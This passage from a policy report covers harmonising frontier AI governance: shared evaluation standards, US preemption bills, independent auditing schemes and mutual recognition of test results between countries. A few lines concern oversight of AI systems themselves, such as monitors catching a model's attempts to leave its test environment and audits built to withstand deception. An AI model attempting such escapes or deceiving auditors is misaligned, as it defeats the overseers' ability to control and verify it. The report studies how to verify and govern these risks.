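Someone has to keep shared methods up to date. Paskov and colleagues proposed that the EU give this job to a standing group of independent experts. The group would publish standards for evaluations and revise them perhaps every year, approve outside evaluators, and check the methods and results of evaluations by companies, the AI Office and others.

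The standards would aim to make evaluations internally valid, externally valid, reproducible and portable. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is true of the test itself and does not come from faulty method. It is externally valid if the result also holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's evaluation of Llama 3, which measured whether the model refused harmful requests but ignored how cheaply users could remove its safeguards with further training. A reproducible evaluation gives consistent results when someone repeats it with the same data and code. A portable one runs easily at another institution, on other computers.

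The EU's Code of Practice already requires the first three, as NAAIMES notes. The Code does not list portability, which matters most for sharing tests between countries. Software such as the UK's Inspect lets evaluators run one another's tests, but Christoph warns that evaluation methods are changing faster than the formal standards that would make results reusable across borders.

RAND's task force, which would judge companies' evaluations, remains a proposal. The AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce in early 2026, but its purpose is to help companies prepare for enforcement, as Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

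Paskov and colleagues also explain how their idea could fail. The group might not be able to match industry salaries, or its procedures might be too slow. Standards could add so much work that they keep new evaluators out of a field that has too few. Standards could also make governments feel safer than they should, since it is hard to tell whether a standard is working.

### Common reports and management standards

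The G7 has the most developed common reporting format. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. The questions cover topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, so readers can compare companies on each topic instead of searching through differently structured documents.

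Companies describe their practices in their own words, so two companies that both say they test for biological risks before release may have run different tests. A common reporting form makes missing answers easy to spot, but the answers cannot be compared unless companies also report the model version, the test settings and the uncertainty in the results.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A company can get a certificate showing that it meets them. The standard helps with some of the governance weaknesses SaferAI's researchers found, such as the lack of a named person in charge of risk.

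The standard does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one stopped at a score of 60% on the biology test and the other at 90%. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that ISO 27001, the older standard for information security, governs how a company works, while AI rules must also deal with how a model behaves, and a model may respond to a new prompt in ways no one saw during certification.

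One proposal is a machine-readable label that travels with each AI system and gives standard figures for bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Each country could then apply its own limits to the same figures. Proponents hope such labels will spread like the "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components. Many suppliers had to provide that list, even without a treaty, because the US government required it when buying software.

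The approach suits quantities that people already know how to measure, such as electricity use, which has an agreed unit. There is no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, and severe risks of that kind are the main subject of the Seoul commitments.

### Harmonisation by override in the United States

The federal government could make American rules uniform without the states' agreement, because federal law can override state law (called preemption). This normally takes an act of Congress, so a president cannot simply cancel a state's AI law.

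In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to draft legislation that would override those laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a national framework to replace state laws the administration considered too burdensome. Neither document repealed a state law.

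On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

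The audits would be twice as frequent as the ones Illinois plans, so overriding state laws would not always weaken the rules. Based on the quoted wording, the draft would probably block the frontier AI laws of all three states. It might well not block the unfair competition and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI, since those do not single out AI.

By September, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill in the Senate, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By mid-September, Congress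 had almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

Anthropic has taken both sides in the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June it asked Congress not to block state laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, require no licence for evaluators, and let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

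The two positions are consistent only if the draft is rigorous, and its critics say it is not. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the text himself.

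None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that a federal standard is possible but that the patchwork of state laws will continue. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill also has to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Unless Congress or a court acts within weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January.

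### The case against uniform rules

Different rules let governments learn from one another. Illinois will try yearly audits from January 2028, and other states can see whether the audits find problems before copying them. A three-year freeze that began in early 2027 would delay that experiment until 2030. But catastrophes are rare, so a state could have bad rules for years without any visible sign. Comparing rules works better for frequent events such as incident reports, because governments can check how many arrive on time and whether they contain anything useful.

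A standard adopted too early can also lock in a poor method. Test questions leak into the data that companies use to train new models, and scores then rise without any real gain in ability. Paskov and colleagues think that rigid standards could be worse than none. But if standards are delayed, every company and regulator will build its own system in the meantime. Faveri and colleagues draw on industries such as telecommunications and nanotechnology to recommend settling definitions and measurements early but keeping the rules adaptable. In practice this could mean numbering each version of a test, setting a date for its review, and letting companies use a different method if they can show that it is better.

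An agreement can also end up only as strict as its least willing participant will accept. If nine countries want companies to report stolen weights within five days and a tenth insists on 30, a unanimous deal will set the limit at 30. The nine can avoid this by signing without the tenth, just as the Paris Call's signatories went ahead without the United States and China. But a frontier AI agreement without the country where most of the leading developers are based will miss much of what it is meant to cover.

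The largest developers may shape whatever rules emerge. They have the staff to attend every meeting, and Anthropic's draft shows how directly a company can take part. Wasi and colleagues warn that incumbents can capture technical standards and use them to keep smaller firms out, for instance by tying the standards to tools they own or making compliance too expensive. But separate national rules also favour large companies, since small firms can least afford to follow several sets. Regulators also need information that developers have about their models. One of the two hosts that RAND's researchers considered for their task force would exclude industry employees from membership but let them give evidence, which seems a fair way to get the information without giving companies a vote.

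Many of these objections are weaker against a common minimum that lets each government go further. Suppose a federal law required companies to report stolen model weights within five days, even if nobody had been hurt. That would improve on all three state laws, which mostly don't require companies to report such thefts. New York could still require a report within 72 hours, unless the federal law also barred states from setting stricter rules.

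Companies would still face several deadlines under a common minimum, so those that want a single rulebook tend to prefer a common maximum. Governments could address much of that complaint by standardizing the contents of reports while letting each country set its own requirements, such as deadlines. A company would fill in one incident report, with the same definitions and required facts everywhere, and send it to each authority by that authority's deadline. Tests could work the same way. Every country would ask for a score measured with the filters off and at the highest reasoning effort, along with its margin of error, and each would decide how high a score to accept.

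## Independent audits of company commitments

Without independent audits, countries would have to trust companies' own incident reports and test scores, even if every country asked for the same ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments of AI companies don't meet this definition because they rely on public documents and products.

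### Three things an auditor can check

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, whether that policy meets an outside standard, or whether a particular model is safe enough. A company can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

Suppose a company's policy requires it to run a biology test before each release, and to add extra safeguards if the model scores above 80%. Its new model scores 70%, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The company has dated records of the test and the signature of the manager in charge. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its policy will pass the company.

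Suppose an outside standard calls for extra safeguards at 60%. The policy would fail that check, however carefully the company followed it. The model could also fail, for example if evaluators found that people with no laboratory training who used it got much further towards making a pathogen than people using an ordinary search engine.

A company can also break its policy without putting anyone in danger, for example by forgetting to get the manager's signature for a harmless model.

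Checking whether a company followed its own safety policy is the easiest part of an audit, because the auditor can do it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But the check is less useful when the policy commits the company to little. For example, an auditor can hardly catch a company breaking a promise that it "may consider" a pause. The public probably cares most about whether the model is safe enough, which is the hardest thing to check because governments have not agreed on how to measure safety.

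### How an audit works

Two competent auditors can disagree about the same company at every step of an audit, and not only because test results vary.

The first step in an audit is to settle its scope. One auditor might look only at the biology tests for a new model, while another also looks at unreleased models that staff use every day. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do well in its tests even if its weights are easy to steal.

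Next, the company gives the auditor access, which can include the model's internals, details of its training, records of the company's computing use, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor who receives only documents chosen by the company might see the score of 70%, while one who interviews staff might learn that an earlier run scored 83% and that a manager asked for a second run.

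The auditor then gathers evidence, often from a sample. Suppose the company updated its models 40 times in a year and skipped the required test four times. An auditor who checks five updates at random has a 57% chance of missing all four skipped tests, and checking 20 reduces that chance to 5%.

Even if both auditors find all four failures, they might disagree about whether a company that ran 36 of 40 tests substantially complied with its policy, especially if the four untested updates were the largest. Unclear policies make this harder to judge, and two auditors could disagree over an unclear policy as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

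The auditor then writes a report, usually with a shorter version for the public. Two auditors with identical findings can give readers different impressions if one mentions the four skipped tests in the public summary and the other mentions them only in the confidential part. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning.

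Before an audit report is published, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors, but an overly accommodating auditor may also let it soften the conclusions. After publication, someone has to make sure that the company fixes the problems the audit found. One auditor might follow up after three months, while another might wait for the next yearly audit.

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, for example when the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. They suggest periodically examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically.

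### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system had certain properties at the time, if the company's information was accurate | Yes; the best current practice |
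| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with less taken on trust | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | As for AAL-2, but with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

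The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Even the best assessments it found in January 2026 lacked features that are standard elsewhere, such as extensive use of non-public information. Developers also had a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that did use such information.

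METR's later review of Anthropic's private risk report seems to have made more use of such information, but it covered only the section on automated research and relied on figures that Anthropic supplied.

A high audit level makes a conclusion more reliable, but not more important. In the biology example, an AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had followed its policy, but the 80% threshold would still be too high. Readers therefore need to know both an audit's level and what the auditor checked.

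Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if governments required more audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their account of current practice could still be accurate, and evaluators are well placed to know how little access companies give them.

### What existing laws require

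Illinois requires independent audits and the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, while California and New York require neither.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Whether the developer followed the required procedures, including its own framework | The risks from the model | Whatever the developer chooses, if anything |
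| How often | Every year from January 2028 | For each new frontier model, then at least every six months for the most capable | No requirement |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Adequate access, with at least 20 business days recommended before release | No requirement |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The extent of outside involvement |

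The company in the biology example could pass the Illinois audit. As METR explains, the auditor must check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required reports on its models, but doesn't have to judge whether those models are safe. The audit could still catch a company that skipped its own tests, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

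The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Its report must cover any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them, how to correct them, and the quality of the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it. A company that fails to get an audit can be fined.

Under the Code, outside evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and information to test the model properly. That may include access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with few safeguards, if the company can provide these securely. Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is long enough for automated tests but probably too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported. Under the Code, the AI Office, rather than the evaluators, decides whether the company's framework is good enough.

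Neither system therefore has one independent auditor do all three checks. A company that operates in both Illinois and the EU will come closer, because an auditor will check its procedures, evaluators its models and a regulator its framework. However, they may never see one another's confidential findings.

### The Joint Commitment

The six companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, have promised audits much sooner than Illinois requires them.

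The document originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines Mascellino's account of the four points with the deadlines Stan reported.

| Point | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
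| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, oversee their work and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

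These promises involve more than checking paperwork, because a control can follow the company's procedures exactly and still not work. For example, an auditor might find that a company had installed the monitoring software it promised, but that the software missed most attempts by a model to leave its test environment.

A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The company then has another month to put its minimum standards in place, so the auditor may start work before it has definite standards to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

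The Joint Commitment also does not set a common standard for all six companies. One could require its monitors to detect 99% of escape attempts and another only 80%, and both could get a clean report. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might narrow such gaps. The Joint Commitment says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

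Opinions differ on whether this is a good start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

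### A standards body for the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers and checks that they follow them.

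Such a body could give companies the common standard that the Joint Commitment lacks. But FINRA works partly because most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and because it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. A company could leave a voluntary AI body if it disliked a test result. The founding companies would also help set the rules for their smaller competitors, unless outsiders controlled the body.

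Other proposals would put evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to include outside evaluators in their development work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company could notice a skipped test when it happened instead of a year later. However, evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may find it harder to write a damning report about those colleagues.

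Elon Musk wants leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them, and few companies will want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check, a duty to fix faults, and clear responsibilities. She warned that evaluations could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

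### Who pays and who chooses

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to go easy on the developer. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years. A harsh report in the first year won't reduce that year's fee, but it could cost the auditor the next $8 million if the developer switches to someone more lenient.

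Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay into a fund from which a regulator hires the auditors. Companies would then no longer choose their own auditors, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

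Waiting periods shrink an already small pool of potential auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. Advisory work also creates conflicts of interest. For example, SaferAI scored the framework it had helped G42 write.

### Too few evaluators

Qualified evaluators are already scarce, as Christoph notes, and demand for them is growing. The Joint Commitment's six signatories each need an auditor by the end of December, the Code calls for repeated evaluations of the most capable models, and yearly audits in Illinois will begin in 2028. A shortage raises prices and also weakens the rules, because the Code excuses companies that cannot find qualified evaluators.

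Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills could form consortia or subcontract. For example, a group that knows how to test models for biological risks might work with a cybersecurity firm and an accounting firm experienced in examining internal controls. Christoph wants the EU to create a light form of accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Faster accreditation would bring in more evaluators, but if it is too easy, companies will have more weak evaluators to choose from.

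The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, the depth of its access and transparency. Christoph urged the European Commission to endorse minimum conditions based on it. If evaluators refused to work below that minimum, a company could not get an easier assessment by finding one willing to accept less access. But a voluntary minimum would be hard to maintain if a company could still find an evaluator that ignored it. Two evaluators could also both meet AEF-1 and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough, because the standard covers the conditions of an evaluation rather than how to judge its results.

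### Keeping secrets without hiding problems

Some details of security and weapons tests must be kept from the public, but auditors in other industries routinely see sensitive information under strict conditions. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on the company's premises and sign confidentiality agreements, as long as the developers provide what the audit reasonably needs.

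Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system analyse it and summarise it for the team. A summary could protect secrets well, but the auditors would have to be sure that the company had not chosen or adjusted the system to leave out unfavourable findings.

Confidentiality is harder to justify once the audit is over. In Illinois, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, and those officials may request access to it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditors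 report to a committee of the company's own board.

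## What mutual recognition between countries would require

An auditor working under Illinois law and an evaluator following the EU's Code of Practice could ask the same company for many of the same records. Mutual recognition would let each government use the other's findings while keeping its own rules. Companies would save money, and regulators with few staff could concentrate on what nobody had checked yet. But if one government's findings were wrong, the other could end up relying on the same mistakes.

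### What a country can accept

A government could accept one test result, all the work of a particular auditor or testing body, or another country's whole legal regime. The table lists these from least to most trust required.

| What the country accepts | What it has to trust | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The tester ran the test as described | Whether the result is good enough, and what the company must do about it |
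| An auditor or testing body | The body will do competent, independent work on models that nobody has built yet | Which bodies to accept, and what to do about their findings |
| A legal regime | The foreign law is strict enough, and the foreign regulator enforces it | Whether to go on accepting the regime |

Suppose Japan's AI Safety Institute finds that a model scores 55% on a biology test. British officials could read how the institute ran the test before accepting the score, and repeat the test if they had doubts. If Britain agreed to accept all the institute's future scores, officials would also need to know how the institute trains its staff and whether companies can pressure it. If Britain treated compliance with Japanese law as compliance with its own, its officials might never see a score.

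A country can also accept a foreign tester without accepting foreign rules. An American laboratory could check a model against the EU's Code, and the AI Office could rely on its report. Trade officials call such checks conformity assessment, which covers any test, inspection or audit of whether a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. Accepting another country's assessments is politically easier than recognising its legal regime, because neither side has to agree that the other's law is as good as its own.

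### From comparing rules to suspending acceptance

Suppose Britain and Japan both required biology tests for frontier models and wanted to accept each other's results. They would start by listing what each side tests, when, and under what authority. The list would have to go beyond statutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of government rules, leaves out most voluntary industry commitments, court rulings and anything to do with defence. That is reasonable for a study of civilian law, but much of the testing that governments do today depends on voluntary agreements with companies. According to the study, defence rules also often go unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

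Next, officials would agree on what to do about the gaps. If Japan tested models with their filters on and Britain tested them with filters off, one country could change its method, or Britain could accept Japan's result for the public version and run only the test with filters off.

Each country would then name the bodies whose work it wanted the other to accept, and someone would have to check that they were competent. National accreditation bodies already do this for ordinary laboratories, and many accept one another's approvals. Accreditation can fail, though. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common problems with certificates. Either the holder doesn't do what the certificate stands for, or the scheme doesn't achieve its aims. A laboratory's staff might ignore its excellent written procedures, or follow them carefully but use a test that misses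 the danger.

A safety test score is hard to judge without the questions, the settings and the model's answers. Some of this material could help someone make a weapon, and some of it belongs to the company. Both governments would need legal power to send this material abroad and to protect what they receive. SB 53, for example, does not provide for sharing incident reports with foreign regulators.

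In joint trials, both institutes would test the same models and compare their conclusions. If they tested 20 models and agreed every time about which were above the threshold, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because two testers who disagreed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 models in a row. They would also learn little from weak models, because any competent tester would put those below the threshold. They would need models close to the threshold, and few companies release enough of them in a year. The institutes could add older models and deliberately altered versions.

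If the trials went well, each country would start accepting the others' results, but only for the model version, test settings and period each result covered. The institutes would then need to keep checking each other, for example by watching tests and repeating a sample of them.

Finally, the agreement would need a way to suspend acceptance of test results. Suppose a British retest scored a model 15 points higher on biology than a Japanese laboratory had. Britain might stop accepting biology results from that laboratory, keep accepting its cybersecurity results, and give companies 60 days to have models already on sale tested again. If the agreement allowed only full acceptance or withdrawal, British officials might tolerate a bad laboratory to avoid a diplomatic row.

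Meeting these requirements would take years. Faveri and colleagues drew up a five-year roadmap for governments that want their AI rules to work together. It puts verification systems in months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration in months 36 to 60. Developers could release several generations of frontier models in that time, so an agreement would have to cover a way of testing rather than one fixed test.

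### What existing law already allows

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body from a non-EU country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that checks certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The foreign body must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Article 39 probably does not cover general-purpose models. It is in the chapter on high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, and general-purpose models have their own chapter. An annotated copy of the Act, *Article 39*, also links the term "conformity assessment" to its legal definition, which covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly and notified bodies do not approve them, so a foreign body would have no approval work to take over.

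If the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement with Canada, for example, a Canadian body might approve a medical device that used a frontier model to read X-rays. The body would check whether the device was safe for patients, but it would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

Recital 127, which explains the thinking behind Article 39, is more ambitious. Under it, the Commission "should actively explore possible international instruments" and pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Recital 127*). But a recital helps to interpret a law and does not create a power by itself, and this one also concerns conformity assessment. The EU would probably need a separate agreement for general-purpose models, though supporters of recognition could cite the recital in favour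 of an agreement on frontier models.

The AI Office can use foreign evidence without a recognition agreement. The Code does not require outside evaluators to be based in the EU, so a company could already send the office a report from an American or British evaluator. The office would be free to accept it, question it or ignore it. A recognition agreement would add a commitment to accept such reports under stated conditions.

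California's SB 53 more clearly allows recognition of another government's rules, but only in a narrow case. The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

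A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules must declare this to the office. California then treats the developer as compliant with those rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates California law. The office must end the arrangement if the federal standard no longer qualifies as a substitute.

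California's clause provides for equivalence rather than mutual recognition, because only California agrees to accept another government's standards. An international agreement could copy some of the clause's good features, including a test for equivalence, a public authority that applies it, and a duty to withdraw acceptance. The clause could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, since a company that chose to follow the guidance could face a California fine for departing from it.

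Under the clause, the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop learning of incidents directly. The clause also doesn't cover safety frameworks or foreign rules, so California could not use it to accept a report made under the EU's Code, even though the Code's rules on stolen weights are stricter.

OpenAI had wanted much broader recognition. Lehane (2025) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the company's behalf on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

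Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also pointed out in the letter that some safety tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that a state doesn't have. That is a strong argument for using federal test results, but a weaker one for excusing a company from publishing a safety framework, since California can require that without access to sensitive information.

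The larger problem is that OpenAI asked California to recognise a company's signature on the Code, and a company can sign the Code and then break it. The AI Act has no certificate of compliance for general-purpose models that California could accept instead. A federal testing agreement would be even weaker evidence, because it is voluntary and OpenAI's agreement covered only capabilities relevant to national security. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, on the blog nomadsvagabonds, made a similar objection and added that the Code required less public disclosure than SB 53. California could have met some of these concerns by accepting the Code's incident reports while still requiring companies to publish their frameworks.

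### An Illinois audit in Brussels

Suppose a developer receives its yearly Illinois audit in March 2029 and plans to release a new model in Europe in June. It has signed the Code and offers the audit to the AI Office as evidence that it complies. The auditor checked the company's procedures but did not assess the safety of its models.

| Duty under the Code | What the Illinois audit could show | What the AI Office would still need |
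|---|---|---|
| Put the safety framework into practice | Whether the company followed its framework, where it departed from it, and how good its internal controls were | Evidence on any duties that the auditor left out |
| Set and justify criteria for acceptable risk | Almost nothing, because the auditor takes the company's criteria as given | Its own judgement of the criteria |
| Have independent evaluators test the model | Whether the company ran the tests in its framework | The evaluators' results for the new model |
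| Assess harmful manipulation | Something, if the framework covers it and the auditor checked that part | An assessment of the risk itself |
| Protect the model's weights | Whether the company followed its written security procedures | Evidence that those procedures meet the Code's minimum |
| Report serious incidents | Perhaps that staff follow an internal reporting procedure | A check against the Code's broader definition and its deadlines |
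| Send a report before release | Background on how the company works | A full report on the June model |

The audit would be most useful on the first duty. The AI Office could use it to learn about missed tests and poor controls without having its own staff review the same records, and then ask what the company had done about them. It should ask for the full audit rather than the redacted version on the company's website, because the redactions might hide the details of a security failure.

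The audit could be misleading about incidents. Illinois probably wouldn't count a theft of weights as an incident if nobody was hurt, so an auditor could find no fault with the company's Illinois reports even if the company had broken the Code by not telling the AI Office about the theft.

Timing would also limit the audit's value. An auditor who finished in March could not have checked tests the company ran in May. The AI Office might reasonably infer that a company with good controls last year still had them, but that inference would be weakest for a company that had just rushed a model to release.

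Illinois could not accept the EU's evaluation in place of its own audit either. Evaluators who tested the model for the EU would learn more about its dangers than the Illinois auditor did, but they might never check whether the company had followed its own framework.

The company could make the audit more useful in Europe by asking the auditor to add a section on whether staff had met the Code's duties, such as searching for incidents in the sources the Code names. The same audit would then produce evidence for both authorities, although model testing would remain separate.

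### What happened in other industries

Other industries have tried each form of recognition.

| Arrangement | What governments accept or review | How long it took | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US agreement, 1998 | Tests and inspections in six sectors, including telecoms equipment and medicines | About two years for telecoms; 21 for medicines inspections | Electrical safety broke down, and medical devices never came into full operation |
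| Common Criteria, 1998 | Security certificates for computer products | An early agreement among five countries grew to about 30 | Members cut back what they accept in 2014 |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | One audit of a manufacturer's quality controls, for five regulators | Three-year pilot, then full operation in 2017 | Small manufacturers complained about the cost |
| Basel peer reviews, 2012 | Whether national banking rules meet a common minimum | Continuing | A bad grade carries no penalty |

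Under the 1998 agreement, an American laboratory could test telecoms equipment against European rules, and a European one could test against American rules. The part covering electrical safety failed largely because the American workplace-safety regulator didn't trust the European laboratories it had to rely on, and insisted on approving them itself. Negotiations on a frontier AI agreement would therefore need to include the AI Office and its American counterpart from the beginning, as well as trade officials.

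Mutual recognition of medicine inspections took so long because American regulators had to be satisfied with the inspectors in every EU country. The two sides made progress after they revised the arrangement in 2017 and began adding countries as each assessment finished. By July 2019 it covered all 28 members. Frontier AI regulators could do the same, recognizing one or two good laboratories first while they continued to assess the others.

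The Common Criteria arrangement shows that countries can be less willing to accept one another's checks when those checks are more demanding. Products receive a level from 1 to 7 according to how thoroughly a laboratory has examined them. Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally accepted them only up to level 2, unless the laboratory used detailed requirements that members had written together. Thorough examinations depend more on the examiner's judgement, so results from different laboratories are harder to compare. Similarly, the result of an automated biology quiz is easier for another country to recognise than an expert's opinion that a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

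The medical device programme, run by Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, is the closest model for the Illinois audit. An auditor visits the manufacturer once and checks it against all five countries' requirements. The regulators approve and monitor the auditing organisations together, and each decides how to use the report. Passing the audit doesn't count as approval to sell a device. The programme works partly because the five countries already had similar requirements for quality controls, but frontier AI laws have much less in common beyond the duty to write a framework.

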